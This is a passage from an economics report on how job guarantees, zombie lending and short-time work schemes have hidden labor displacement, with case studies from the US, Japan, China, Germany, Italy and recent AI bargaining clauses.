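The 1937 firemen's agreement required a fireman on every new diesel above the weight limit, so the railroads had to keep hiring for a job that was disappearing. Nearly all the later contracts protected particular workers rather than positions. The Pacific Coast agreement covered "present fully registered" men, "minus attrition", and the newspaper publishers' guarantee covered 1,785 individuals. New York's press operators settled the main terms of their own dispute in 1978. The Harvard Crimson's *N.Y. Papers and Union Accept Basic Principles* (1978) reported that their guarantee covered "regular" pressmen and let the publishers reduce their workforce.

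Employers can afford to pay much more per worker for a guarantee that ends when the current workers have left than for a permanent rule requiring a set number of jobs. If the 1,785 printers had an average of 15 years left to work, the publishers owed them about 27,000 years of pay in total, and the annual bill fell with every retirement. A rule requiring 1,785 printing jobs would have cost the same every year for as long as it lasted.

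Union members, who voted on the contract, had little reason to object to it, and the people who might have become printers in 1985 had no vote. Within the unions, the least senior members did worst. The arbitrators' ruling immediately ended the jobs of firemen with less than two years' service, and junior dockworkers on the Pacific Coast received half as many guaranteed hours as senior ones. Part of the burden fell on newcomers, who lost access to well-paid work, although no statistic counts the people who would otherwise have been hired as printers.

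In an occupation under such a contract, few workers lose their jobs, employers hire almost no beginners, and the average age rises each year. Railroad firemen are a partial exception. After 1972 the railroads could still hire new firemen as trainee engineers, which worked because they still needed engineers.

### Bargaining over automation and AI

Some unions are still negotiating over the same machines. In February 2025, dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts voted by nearly 99 percent for a contract that raises wages by 62 percent over six years. Eavis (2025) reported that it guarantees jobs when employers introduce technology that can move cargo autonomously. The vote followed a short strike in October 2024, the dockworkers' first full-scale walkout since 1977. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains that dockworkers have received a royalty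 on container cargo since 1960 to make up for the work they lost to containers. Employers had been keeping half of the royalties above a certain tonnage, but they will pay the full amount under the new contract. Workers who share in the savings from a machine can benefit from it even as their numbers fall.

People disagree about whether automation reduces employment on the docks at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* reports the union's prediction of job losses, but also describes cases in which automated ports handled more containers and needed more workers. It adds that growth or decline in trade may affect employment more than automation does.

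Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The writers' contract barred studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. Separately, it set a minimum of three to six writers for most series, depending on the number of episodes. The minimum protects posts, as the firemen's agreement did, and leaves them open to newcomers. The actors won the right to refuse digital replicas of themselves. When a studio makes a replica with an actor's participation and uses it in place of the actor, it generally must pay for the days the actor would have worked. The studio then pays a person for a machine's work, as in the Jobs Bank, but only when it uses that person's likeness.

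Agreements in 2026 have been more modest. Eastern Illinois University promised its staff union that it would not eliminate positions through layoffs "as a direct result" of using generative AI, according to contract terms collected by the American teachers' union AFT (2026). Under that wording, the university could still abolish a post when its holder retires. It would also be hard to prove that AI, and not a tight budget, directly caused a layoff.

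A bookshop in Washington, D.C., accepted stricter language in a three-year contract covering seven people. AI may enhance the employees' work but cannot replace or displace human labor, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, negotiated with an alliance of its unions on a much larger scale. According to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*, the agreement gives workers a say in decisions about AI, which could affect which tasks the company automates and how quickly.

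Many employers will resist even limited promises. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (October 2026) described two large unions bringing AI clauses into contract talks and an arbitration ruling that showed employers opposing such clauses.

None of the AI agreements signed in 2026 matches the promises of 1974 or 1984. A union can obtain a lifetime guarantee when the employer badly wants its consent to a particular machine, but most employers today can introduce AI without anyone's consent.

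### Why most offices are different

The unions that won guarantees could stop a whole industry. A ship that nobody unloads costs its owner money every day, and a newspaper is hard to sell a day late. A few employers negotiated together, and most of the workers were in a few ports, plants and composing rooms, which made it easy to organize a strike and to see who had become surplus. GM had a list of the people in its Jobs Bank, so nobody had to estimate their number from productivity figures.

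Only about 6 percent of American private sector employees belong to a union, and the share is lower in finance and professional services. An accounting firm's staff would also struggle to stop work at competing firms. If only one firm guaranteed its employees' jobs, clients could move to cheaper firms. Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that even high union membership is sometimes not enough in a technological transition, and recommends bargaining for a whole industry at once. That would spread the cost of job guarantees across competitors, much as the railroads' national agreements did, but few American industries bargain this way.

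AI may also weaken strikes. The *Daily News* had to buy new equipment and train other staff before it could print without its printers. An office that already uses AI for most of a department's work can keep working through a strike with much less preparation.

Government offices come closer to the old conditions. About a third of American public employees belong to unions, many of them do office work, and a city government has no local competitor that could take its taxpayers by employing fewer people. Contract guarantees could keep surplus office workers employed there for years, as long as the government has the money to pay them.

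## Can banks and governments keep surplus jobs alive in failing firms?

GM ended its Jobs Bank when it could no longer pay for it. A firm that is losing money can keep its staff longer if a bank or government covers the loss. A bank may do this because it would rather lend more than admit an old loan has gone bad, and a government may do it because it wants to avoid unemployment.

### How a bad loan keeps people employed

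Suppose a building company can no longer pay the interest on its $10 million bank loan. If the bank calls in the loan, it must sell whatever the builder pledged as security and record the shortfall as a loss. Losses reduce the bank's capital, the owners' money that international rules require it to hold. A bank close to the minimum may prefer to cut the interest rate, postpone repayment, or lend the builder the money to pay the interest, so the loan still looks sound in its accounts.

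Japanese rules in the 1990s made this attractive, as Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008) explain in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*. A bank usually had to set aside 70 percent of the value of a loan to a borrower "at risk", but at most 15 percent if it had restructured the loan. For the builder's $10 million loan, restructuring would cut the amount set aside from $7 million to $1.5 million. With a capital requirement of 8 percent, the $5.5 million difference could support almost $70 million of other lending.

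The builder is now a zombie firm. No creditor is forcing it to cut costs, so it keeps workers it would otherwise have dismissed. It can also bid low for contracts, which takes sales from healthier builders or forces them to lower their prices. Those rivals also have to pay more for workers, because the zombie keeps people who would otherwise be looking for jobs. Lower profits make it harder for the healthy builders to borrow, so they expand less, and some new firms never start. Caballero and colleagues call the arrangement "a very inefficient program to sustain employment", with the government carrying the risk because it guaranteed the banks' deposits.

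### How many Japanese firms were zombies?

Japanese share prices fell about 60 percent within three years of their 1989 peak, and commercial land, which secured many bank loans, lost half its value in the ten years after 1992. Many banks kept lending to insolvent customers, hoping the customers would recover or the government would step in. According to Chicago Booth's *Zombie Lending in Japan*, the government encouraged banks to lend more to small and medium-sized firms after 1998.

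Banks do not announce which loans they are subsidizing, so Caballero and colleagues inferred it from the interest that listed firms paid. For each firm and year they calculated the least that even an excellent borrower could have paid:

minimum interest = short-term loans × best short-term rate + long-term loans × best long-term rate + bonds × lowest recent bond rate.

They counted any firm that paid less than this minimum as a zombie. They deliberately ignored profits because they wanted to test whether zombies did harm, and an industry full of loss-making firms performs badly by definition.

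Zombies made up 5 to 15 percent of listed Japanese firms in the years up to 1993, and always more than 25 percent after 1994. They were smaller than average and held about 15 percent of all assets. Their share of assets rose from 3 to 10 percent in manufacturing, but from 4 to 20 percent in construction. Caballero and colleagues suggest that protecting Japanese manufacturers would have taken enormous subsidies because they competed with foreign firms. As with organizational slack, surplus resources survived longest where competition was weak.

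Caballero and colleagues then used annual data on roughly 1,800 to 2,500 firms from 1981 to 2002 to see how healthy firms fared as zombies took up more of their industry. Healthy firms in industries with more zombies invested less and added fewer employees. If the zombie share had stayed at its earlier average, a typical healthy wholesaler would have invested more over the ten years from 1993, by an amount equal to 43 percent of its capital, or 17 percent on a more cautious estimate. A typical healthy real estate company's workforce would have grown by 9.5 percentage points more over the decade, or about 3 points on the cautious estimate.

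The employment result is weaker than the investment result. An industry in trouble will have both more zombie firms and less hiring, even if neither causes the other. When Caballero and colleagues allowed for the conditions in each industry in each year, the employment effect was only just distinguishable from chance. When they also allowed for each firm's sales growth, it was no longer distinguishable. The investment effect remained after both adjustments. Some economists doubt that bank lending explains much of Japan's stagnation. Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott argued in 2002 that the main causes were slower productivity growth and a shorter working week.

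### The share depends on the definition

Caballero and colleagues tried 20 variants of their test, and the zombies' share of assets in 2002 ranged from 11 to 28 percent. Most later researchers instead use the interest coverage ratio, which is a firm's operating profit divided by its interest payments. A ratio below one means the firm does not earn enough to pay the interest on its debt.

*The Walking Dead?* (Adalet McGowan, Andrews and Millot, 2018), a study from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counted a firm as a zombie if its ratio had been below one for three years and it was at least ten years old. The age limit leaves out start-ups that have yet to make a profit. *Corporate zombies* (Banerjee and Hofmann, 2020), from the Bank for International Settlements, required two years below one, and the firm's market value relative to its assets also had to be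 below the median for its industry. The second condition leaves out firms that lose money now but that investors expect to do well.

The same two economists used a different definition in an earlier paper. Under that definition, zombies rose from about 2 percent of listed firms in the 1980s to 12 percent in 2016, according to Central Banking's *Zombie firms drag down productivity in economy*. Under the later definition, they rose from 4 percent in the late 1980s to 15 percent in 2017.

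*이자도 못내는 한계기업 28% 육박.. 韓, 다른 나라보다 더 빨리 늘었다* (정, 2026) reports the newest international figures, which come from the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby. In 2025, 30.7 percent of listed American firms and 27.6 percent of listed Korean firms were zombies, meaning they persistently earned too little to cover their interest payments. If a single year of falling short is enough to count, the figures rise to 44.0 percent in the United States and 43.9 percent in Korea, compared with 27.0 percent in Germany and 9.8 percent in Japan.

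| Test | Firms covered | Share that are zombies |
|---|---|---|
| Pays less interest than the best borrowers would | Listed, Japan, 2002 | 15% of assets |
| The same for three years running | Listed, Japan, 2002 | 9% of assets |
| Profit below interest for three years, at least ten years old | Italy, 2013 | 6% of firms, 10% of jobs |
| Profit below interest and low market value for two years | Listed, 14 advanced economies, 2017 | 15% of firms, 5% of jobs |
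| Profit below interest for three years | Listed, US and Korea, 2025 | 31% and 28% of firms |
| Profit below interest in one year | Listed, US and Korea, 2025 | 44% and 44% of firms |

Such figures are hard to compare. 이 (2026), in *'10곳 중 4곳' 韓 좀비기업 위기, 日 '잃어버린' 시기 3배 달해*, concludes that Korea's problem is nearly three times as bad as Japan's was, because 39.9 percent of audited Korean firms could not cover their interest in 2025, while 14 percent of Japanese firms were zombies in 2011. But the Korean figure counts a single bad year. Counts of the same market can also differ. The June study put 32.6 percent of firms on Kosdaq, Korea's market for smaller companies, in this group, while 김 (2026), in *살아나는 기업보다 무너지는 기업 3.3배…코스닥 '부실의 늪'*, gives 30.3 percent for the same year. The share of zombie firms is not rising everywhere, and in India it fell from 8.1 percent of listed companies in 2017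 to 5.5 percent in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Corporate India sheds zombie firms as debt-servicing capacity improves* (2026).

The coverage ratio can also classify a firm as a zombie only because interest rates have risen. A firm with $20 million of debt and a profit of $1 million owes $800,000 a year at an interest rate of 4 percent and passes the test. At 6 percent it owes $1.2 million and becomes a zombie. Some of the increase since 2021 could therefore come from higher interest rates rather than from the cheap credit that keeps zombies alive. The American figure probably also includes many drug developers and technology companies that rely on shareholders' money while they develop a product.

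A firm may also be short of money without being badly run. In *Lending to Unhealthy Firms*, Peek and Chakraborty distinguish financial distress from what they call technical distress, and point out that a financially distressed firm may still be productive enough to justify a loan.

### Zombies shrink, but slowly

Zombie firms cut staff, which limits how much labor displacement they can hide. Banerjee and Hofmann found that these firms reduced employment by about 7 percent a year, while other listed firms increased it by almost 4 percent. A firm shrinking by 7 percent a year still has 80 percent of its staff after three years and about half after ten, but few firms stay zombies for ten years. Of those that became zombies after the mid-1980s, about 60 percent had recovered by 2017, though often only temporarily, and 25 percent had gone bankrupt or been bought.

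Listed zombie firms are mostly small, so although they made up 15 percent of firms, they had only 5 percent of the jobs. The OECD study also covered unlisted companies and found that zombies had a larger share of jobs in some countries, including 14 percent in Belgium. In its data, firms with at least 250 employees were nearly twice as likely to be zombies as those with fewer than 20. Adalet McGowan and colleagues suggest that governments and banks are keener to rescue an employer when many jobs depend on it.

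Nobody has shown conclusively that zombie firms harm their healthy rivals. Adalet McGowan and colleagues found, as in Japan, that healthy firms invested and hired less in industries with more zombies, but they warn that these are correlations. Their method also compares healthy firms with zombies, so it cannot show whether the healthy firms would be better off if the zombies closed. They cite work by Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini, who linked Italian firms to their banks and used the banks' lack of capital as a proxy for zombie lending. Healthy firms lost ground relative to zombies, but there were signs that the zombies' survival also helped healthy firms, at least in the short run, because fewer layoffs in a slump mean more customers with money to spend. In Korea, a central bank paper from June 2026 again found lower investment, employment and productivity at healthy firms where zombies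 were common, according to 메트로신문's *한계기업 많을수록 정상기업 투자·고용도 줄었다* (2026).

### Japan's employees with nothing to do

Loans let failing Japanese firms afford surplus staff, but firms also kept them because large companies had promised their regular employees a career for life, and courts generally upheld layoffs only after the employer had tried everything else. Profitable companies therefore kept surplus staff too. The Japanese call this in-house unemployment, and since the 1970s they have used the term "window-seat tribe" for older office workers given a desk by the window and little to do.

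A company with too many workers first cut overtime and bonuses. Then it sent employees to subsidiaries and suppliers, often paying part of their wages while they were away. Some later moved permanently, usually for lower pay. The state paid part of the wages of workers whom employers sent home, retrained or transferred, using a subsidy introduced in 1975 that was an early form of short-time work. Steelmakers relied heavily on both the transfers and the subsidy.

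Japan's unemployment rate rose only from 2.1 percent in 1991 to 3.4 percent in 1997, even though share and land prices had been falling for years. In its 1999 economic white paper, the government estimated that companies had 2.28 million surplus workers, about 4 percent of all employees. If they had all lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment that year would have been about 8 percent instead of 4.7 percent.

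The concealment became harder to finance after November 1997, when Hokkaido Takushoku Bank and Yamaichi Securities, one of Japan's four largest brokers, collapsed within days of each other. In 1998 the government nationalized two more banks, and in March 1999 it put about 7.5 trillion yen into the largest surviving banks. That October, Nissan announced that it would close five plants and cut 21,000 jobs. Electronics companies cut jobs in 2001 and 2002, mostly through early retirement offers. Unemployment averaged 5.4 percent in 2002. That autumn a new financial services minister told the big banks to halve the proportion of bad loans on their books by March 2005, and they did.

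So the surplus had built up over most of a decade, and employers took roughly another decade to work it off. Much of this second stage also didn't show up in total employment. Between 1997 and 2005 the number of regular employees fell from about 38 million to under 34 million, but the number of part-time, temporary and contract workers rose by nearly five million, so Japan had about 50 million employees at both dates.

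Young people bore much of the burden. Companies that would not dismiss older employees could still hire fewer young ones, and large Japanese employers recruit mostly from each year's new graduates. The share of university graduates who went straight into a job fell from 81 percent in 1991 to 55 percent in 2003. The economist Yuji Genda found that firms with many older employees cut back more on hiring the young. Those who missed their chance often stayed in temporary work. Genda, Ayako Kondo and Souichi Ohta compared Japanese and American men who had left school when jobs were scarce, and found that the damage to less educated men faded in the United States but persisted in Japan. In 2019, when members of this "employment ice age" generation were mostly in their late thirties and forties, the government was still setting up a program to find them permanent jobs.

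Japan also went back to supporting weak borrowers. Under a 2009 law, passed after the global financial crisis, banks had to do all they could to accept small firms' requests for more time to repay or lower interest. 이 reports that banks agreed to more than 90 percent of requests before the law expired in March 2013. The number of Japanese zombie firms reached about 273,000 in 2011, the most since the law took effect.

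### China's state firms

Chinese state enterprises kept surplus staff for longer than Japanese companies but shed them much faster. Under the planned economy, urban officials assigned people to a workplace for life, and the workplace provided their housing, medical care and pension. The state had no unemployment to report because every worker had a job. Estimates of the surplus in the mid-1990s ranged from about a fifth of the workforce to a third or more. When the enterprises began to lose money to private and foreign-owned competitors, state banks covered the losses with loans that many of the enterprises could never repay.

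China's Communist Party decided in 1997 to close, merge or sell most small state firms and to restructure the large ones. From 1998 to 2003, by the government's own count, state enterprises laid off about 28 million people. Employment at state-owned organizations fell from 113 million in 1995 to 72 million in 2002, partly because some firms changed owners and kept their staff. In 1999 the government removed about 1.4 trillion yuan of bad loans from the banks' books.

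Even then, the official statistics missed most of the displacement. Many laid-off workers were classed as *xiagang*, or "off post". They stayed on their employer's books for up to three years and received a small allowance, so the unemployment register, which showed a rate of about 4 percent in 2002, did not include them. John Giles, Albert Park and Juwei Zhang estimated from household surveys that the true rate among permanent city residents rose from 6.1 percent in early 1996 to 11.1 percent in September 2002.

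The two countries differed in who could end the arrangement. In Japan, thousands of companies and their banks each had reasons to wait, and companies shrank their workforces over years through hiring freezes and early retirement. China's government owned both the firms and the banks, and once it stopped paying, the jobs disappeared within about five years. The Chinese economy was growing fast enough for private firms to hire many of the workers, but women and older people had the most trouble finding new jobs.

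### Which AI losses could a zombie hide?

Banks and governments in both countries propped up firms that had lost money for many reasons, and new technology was seldom the main one. Weak firms are also usually slow to adopt new technology. Banerjee and Hofmann found that zombie firms invested about 8 percent of their capital a year in research and organization, compared with 10 percent at other firms. A zombie firm is therefore more likely to be one that still works the old way while a rival uses AI than one where software has quietly taken over the work.

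Suppose the report-writing firm has bought no software, while its leaner rival employs five writers who use AI and charges $300 a report. The old firm's ten people still write 100 reports by hand, and the firm loses $30,000 a month by matching the rival's price. If a bank lends it that much every month, all ten keep their jobs.

Nobody at the old firm is idle, and if one person left, it would deliver ten fewer reports. By the usual definition it has no surplus workers. But the rival could write the same reports with five more people, so the loan is hiding the loss of five jobs. Output per worker would look very different if the displacement had happened inside the firm. Here the old firm produces ten reports a person and the rival 20. A widening productivity gap between firms in the same industry would be a sign of this kind of hidden displacement. Caballero and colleagues also found such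 a gap in Japan where zombie firms were common.

Zombie firms may adopt AI faster than they adopt other technologies. They cannot finance the large investment that robots require, but they can rent AI by the month, and their shortage of cash gives them a strong motive to try it. They would probably use it to cut their wage bills, though, which would make the displacement visible.

The number of jobs involved is probably modest. If zombie firms employ 5 percent of workers, as they did among listed firms in 2017, and AI has made a fifth of those jobs unprofitable, lenders are hiding the loss of 1 percent of all jobs. If they employ 10 percent, as in Italy, the share is 2 percent. Two percent of U.S. jobs is more than three million, but zombie firms that cut their staff by 7 percent a year would shed a fifth of their jobs in about three years anyway.

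Banks may also be less willing to keep lending to the kind of firm that AI threatens. Japan's zombie firms were often builders and property companies, whose land gave banks some hope of getting their money back, but a translation agency has little collateral to offer. Sales and profits at Japanese translation firms have fallen for three straight years, according to *翻訳業が苦境、利益は3年で7割減* (2026), a report by the credit research company Tokyo Shoko Research. Profits are down 70 percent over that time, and some firms have gone bankrupt competing with AI.

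### Does credit in late 2026 favor zombies?

*The rise of zombie firms*, the earlier paper by Banerjee and Hofmann, found that lower interest rates tend to raise the share of zombie firms even after allowing for other causes. In late 2026 rates are rising in several places. The Bank of Japan raised its main rate to about 1.25 percent in September, high by the standards of the past 30 years. 李 and 蓝 (2026) report in *调查显示日本4月至9月企业破产数创新高* that 5,373 Japanese companies failed between April and September, the most in that half of the year since 2013. A record 240 of them failed because they could not find enough workers. When other firms are struggling to hire, employers have less reason to keep surplus staff, and governments have less reason to pay for it.

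In Europe, the companies with the lowest credit ratings will soon have to replace old loans while rates are rising, according to Euronews' *Which companies face the steepest borrowing costs in Europe?* (2026). American lenders are also marking down weak borrowers. Corporate loans trading below 80 cents on the dollar total $131 billion, more than twice the figure a year earlier, according to a financial blog post, *$131 billion in distressed loans puts the squeeze on software companies* (Mark, 2026). A bank can carry a loan at full value for years if nobody else sees it, but the price of a traded loan is public. Private credit funds, which lend to many software companies and rarely sell the loans, can wait longer. They sometimes let a borrower add unpaid interest to its debt, much as Japanese banks did.

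South Korea looks most like Japan in the 1990s. Firms that cannot cover their interest now account for almost 30 percent of lending to small and medium-sized companies, according to *중소기업 대출 30%가 '한계기업'…한은 "부실위험 확대는 아냐"* (박, 2026). The Bank of Korea does not think the risk of default has grown. Some of the struggling industries are ones that AI can affect. In the June study, 37 percent of listed Korean firms in professional, scientific and technical services were zombies, and 33 percent in information and communications, compared with 26 percent in manufacturing.

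## How long did firms hold on in past recessions, and how did it end?

In a recession, sales fall but the wage bill does not, so firms have to decide whether they can still afford their surplus workers. Since 1990, American firms have mostly cut jobs and then been slow to hire again. European firms, like Japanese firms in the 1990s, have more often kept workers on, and in several countries the state has paid part of the cost.

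### American recoveries without jobs

Until the 1980s, American employment usually recovered soon after output. The recession of 1981–82 ended in November 1982, and a year later the country had as many payroll jobs as before the recession. A jobless recovery followed each of the next three recessions. Unemployment kept rising for 15 months after the recession that ended in March 1991. After the one that ended in November 2001, employers kept cutting jobs for 21 months, according to payroll counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

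| Recession | Payroll jobs lost | Months until payrolls regained their earlier peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–82 | 3% | 28 |
| 1990–91 | 1.5% | 32 |
| 2001 | 2% | 48 |
| 2007–09 | 6% | 76 |
| 2020 | 14% | 28 |

The recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 were mild, yet jobs took longer to return than after the much deeper one of 1981–82.

In the two years after November 2001, American output grew by about 6 percent while payrolls shrank by more than half a million. Firms may have discovered that they could do without workers they had kept on, in which case the recession released a surplus that had built up earlier. Ordinary productivity growth is another possible explanation. If output per worker rises by 3 percent a year, output has to grow by about 6 percent in two years before firms need more workers. Jordi Galí, Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters favored this second explanation in *Slow Recoveries* (2012).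 They found no significant change over time in the relation between output and employment, and argued that the recoveries after 1991, 2001 and 2009 were slow rather than jobless.

### Do firms put off reorganizing until business is bad?

Kathryn Koenders and Richard Rogerson, in *Organizational Dynamics Over the Business Cycle* (2005), suggested why a recession might lead firms to cut a hidden surplus of workers. Managers can spend their time expanding the firm or making it more efficient. When business is good, expansion is more profitable, so inefficiencies accumulate. When sales fall, managers turn to reorganizing and find that they can produce the same output with fewer people. The longer the good times last, the more surplus workers firms cut in the recession.

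David Berger's *Countercyclical Restructuring and Jobless Recoveries* (2012) has a similar model, in which firms grow "fat" in booms and dismiss their least productive workers in recessions. Berger argues that this pattern began only in the 1980s because unions, which had made it hard for firms to choose whom to dismiss, were losing that power. The relationship between output per worker and the business cycle changed most in the states and industries where unions declined most.

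Waiting for a recession to reorganize makes sense only if the saving is small. Suppose reorganizing the report-writing firm would stop work for half a month. In good times that costs 50 reports, or $30,000 in sales. In a slump, when the writers have little to do anyway, it costs almost nothing. If reorganizing would save $1,000 a month and the manager expects a slump in two years, waiting costs $24,000 and is the cheaper choice. But if AI has made five of the ten writers surplus, reorganizing would save $30,000 a month and pay for itself in one month. A firm that knew this would not wait for a recession. The theory therefore explains why many small inefficiencies survive a boom better than it explains why a firm would keep twice the staff it needs. For that to happen, managers would have to be unaware of the surplus or unwilling to act on it.

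### When routine jobs disappeared

The best-known evidence that firms let displaced workers go in recessions comes from Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu's *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, first circulated in 2012. They studied routine occupations, in which people follow set procedures, such as clerks and machine operators. These jobs are mostly in the middle of the pay scale, and computers and industrial machines have taken over much of the work. Jaimovich and Siu found that about nine tenths of the fall in routine employment since the mid-1980s happened within a year of a recession. They also calculated that if routine jobs had bounced back as they did after earlier recessions, the later recoveries would not have been jobless.

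This does not prove that firms had been carrying surplus clerks. Suppose that machines remove 2 percent of routine jobs every year, that growing demand adds 2 percent in a normal year, and that a recession takes away 4 percent. Routine employment then stays level in normal years, because growth gives displaced workers other work, and falls by 6 percent in a recession year. All of the net loss occurs in the recession, even though machines displace people at the same pace throughout and no firm ever has a surplus.

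Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan raised another objection in *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle* (2015). Many middle-skill jobs are in construction and durable-goods manufacturing, which recessions hit hard, so some of the job losses that seem to come from automation come from lower demand for houses and cars.

Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, looked for more direct signs of reorganization in job advertisements. Employers raised their skill requirements more in American metropolitan areas that the 2007–09 recession hit harder, and the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015. Areas and firms where requirements rose also invested more in equipment. The effect was strongest in routine office occupations, whose pay rose relative to other jobs.

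An employer with many applicants can raise its hiring requirements without changing the job. Alicia Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance found that American employers relaxed their requirements between 2010 and 2014 as applicants became scarcer. But a surplus of applicants alone does not explain why the difference between areas lasted so long, or why firms also bought equipment and paid more.

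In an earlier version of their paper, Hershbein and Kahn (2016) attributed the increase partly to existing firms and partly to newer firms replacing older ones. When a new firm replaces an old one, no manager has to decide that any workers are no longer needed. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* quotes Hershbein and Kahn's worry that when change comes in bursts, "large numbers of workers can find their skills depreciated at the same time".

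If technology caused jobless recoveries, they should also appear in other countries that use the same machines. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, tested this with data on 71 recessions in 17 countries and 28 industries between 1970 and 2011. Output recovered more slowly after the more recent recessions, but employment did not. Job recoveries also had not slowed in industries that relied more on routine tasks or were more exposed to robots.

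The United States was an exception. According to Graetz and Michaels, employment there grew by more than five percentage points on average in the first two years of recoveries in the 1970s and 1980s, and by less than one since the 1990s. In a summary from IZA, a German labor research institute, they suggest this may be because American firms adopted technology differently or because American policies and institutions changed. Longer unemployment benefits could have slowed hiring, and weaker unions could have made it easier to replace workers during a recession, as in Berger's model.

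So recessions seem to expose workers whom machines have displaced mainly where employers can dismiss people cheaply, and even in the United States economists disagree about how much of the job loss was due to automation. The 2020 recession also fits poorly with Koenders and Rogerson's explanation. It followed the longest American expansion on record, more than ten years, so firms should have accumulated an unusually large surplus of workers. Yet payrolls recovered in 28 months, less than half the time they needed after 2008, from a loss more than twice as large. Government spending and the reopening of businesses explain much of that speed.

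Gordon and Sayed's finding that firms made "excess layoffs" in 2008–09 is also evidence against a hidden surplus of workers. A firm that dismisses people it never needed does not have to replace them when sales recover. If American firms spent years rebuilding their staffs, many of the workers they had dismissed were not surplus.

### How short-time work operates

Many European governments help firms keep employees on reduced hours by making up part of the pay those employees lose. Germany has had such a scheme for a century. A firm applies to the employment office and documents an unavoidable shortfall in orders. Its works council, which represents the employees, must agree. The firm then pays employees for the hours they work, advances them the state's contribution for the hours they don't, and claims that contribution back from the unemployment insurance fund.

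For example, a German employee who normally earns €3,000 a month after tax and goes to half time gets €1,500 from the firm. The fund replaces 60 percent of the missing €1,500 (67 percent for a parent), which adds €900. The employee therefore receives €2,400, or 80 percent of normal pay, for half the work.

Short-time work makes labor hoarding less expensive for the firm. In the earlier example, the firm should dismiss an employee who costs $5,000 a month and brings in only $3,000 if the work is never coming back. Under short-time work, it can cut hours and pay by two fifths, lowering the wage to $3,000. If it still owes social insurance contributions equal to a tenth of the missing pay, it loses $200 a month, less than the $400 monthly loss it would accept to keep the worker indefinitely. A firm therefore has little reason to dismiss anyone while the subsidy lasts, even if the work has gone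 for good, and the surplus labor shows up only in records of hours worked.

### Germany in 2008 and 2009

German output fell by 6.6 percent from its peak in early 2008, while US output fell by 4.1 percent. But as Burda and Hunt (2011) report in *What Explains the German Labor Market Miracle in the Great Recession?*, German employment fell by only 0.5 percent, compared with 5.6 percent in the United States. German unemployment rose briefly from 7.4 to 7.9 percent. The value of German manufacturing output fell by 23 percent. Going by past recessions, a drop that large should have cut manufacturing jobs by about 16 percent, but they fell by about 4 percent.

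Output fell by about 7 percent in a year while the number of people at work barely changed, so output per worker also fell by about 7 percent. Shorter hours account for a little under half of that drop. The rest came from lower output per hour, which had risen in each of the four previous German recessions. Labor hoarding in a slump therefore shows up clearly in output per worker, but it would not if AI had taken over the same amount of work, because output would have held up.

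Short-time work peaked in May 2009, when about 1.5 million people were on it. The hours they lost equalled about 400,000 jobs, or 1 percent of employment. The 400,000 figure overstates the number of jobs the scheme saved, because some firms would have kept their staff even without it.

Burda and Hunt doubt that short-time work explains the German "miracle". In the recession of 1973–75, employees lost a similar number of hours to the scheme. Output then fell by only 2.4 percent, but employment fell by 4.3 percent. They offer three other explanations for why so many people kept their jobs in 2008–09:

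- **Cautious hiring.** German firms had hired fewer people in the boom of 2005–07 than their sales would have suggested, partly because they doubted that it would last. This accounts for about 40 percent of the job losses that economists expected but that never came.
- **Wage restraint.** Pay had stagnated since 2001, which may explain another 20 percent.
- **Working time accounts.** Burda and Hunt could not put a figure on these, but think they help explain the remaining 40 percent. Employees work extra hours in busy periods without overtime pay, and take the time off later on full pay. By 2005, 48 percent of workers had such an account, up from 33 percent in 1998.

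Working-time accounts discouraged layoffs because a firm that dismissed a worker with hours in credit had to pay for those hours at the overtime rate or give the time off first. In November 2007, Germany's federal labor court ruled that a firm could not lay off a worker if a colleague doing the same job still had hours in credit. By the time a firm had used up everyone's credit, the recovery might be close enough that layoffs were no longer worth the expense.

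Cautious hiring matters most for hidden displacement. Part of Germany's steady employment came from firms having hired cautiously before the recession, rather than from their keeping surplus workers. A firm that adds few staff as it grows has less to cut after a shock, so its headcount can stay level without anyone being idle.

German firms that hoarded labor were right to expect demand to recover. Germany had no housing bubble, and its slump came from a collapse in world trade that soon reversed. Most of the surplus workers returned to normal hours. The average number of people on short-time work fell from about 1.1 million in 2009 to 500,000 in 2010 and 150,000 in 2011, while total employment grew.

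### What happened in Italy when the subsidy ran out

Italy's slump lasted much longer. Europe's debt crisis soon followed the financial crisis of 2008–09, and the fall in demand that firms had expected to be temporary persisted. In 2013 almost 5 percent of the Italian workforce was on short-time work, which cost about half a percent of national income.

Under the most important program during that slump, the state replaced about 80 percent of lost earnings, up to a cap. Firms paid a fee of only 3 to 4.5 percent of the subsidy. Officials approved almost every application, and firms typically used the program for 12 months.

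Giupponi and Landais (2022), in *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions*, estimated the subsidy's effects using two eligibility rules. A firm generally needed more than 15 full-time employees, and it had to belong to an administrative category that officials had made eligible in the 1970s. Firms in the same narrow industry could belong to different categories. The researchers compared firms in eligible categories just above the size threshold with those just below it. To remove the effect of stricter dismissal law, which also began at 15 employees, they subtracted the same difference among firms in categories that could not get the subsidy at any size.

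The subsidy cut hours per employee by about 40 percent and raised the number of employees by about 45 percent, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Total hours worked were therefore about 13 percent lower (0.60 × 1.45 = 0.87). Headcount still fell at the subsidized firms, but by much less than it would have without the subsidy. The firms had roughly 5 to 25 employees, so the figures may not apply to large companies.

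Both effects, including the extra jobs, disappeared almost immediately once a firm's subsidy ended. Two years later, the affected workers' earnings and benefits came to 65 to 70 percent of their earlier level, slightly better than those of similar workers who had been laid off at the start. This comparison of workers is less reliable than the comparison of firms, because firms that applied for the subsidy were often in worse trouble than those that did not.

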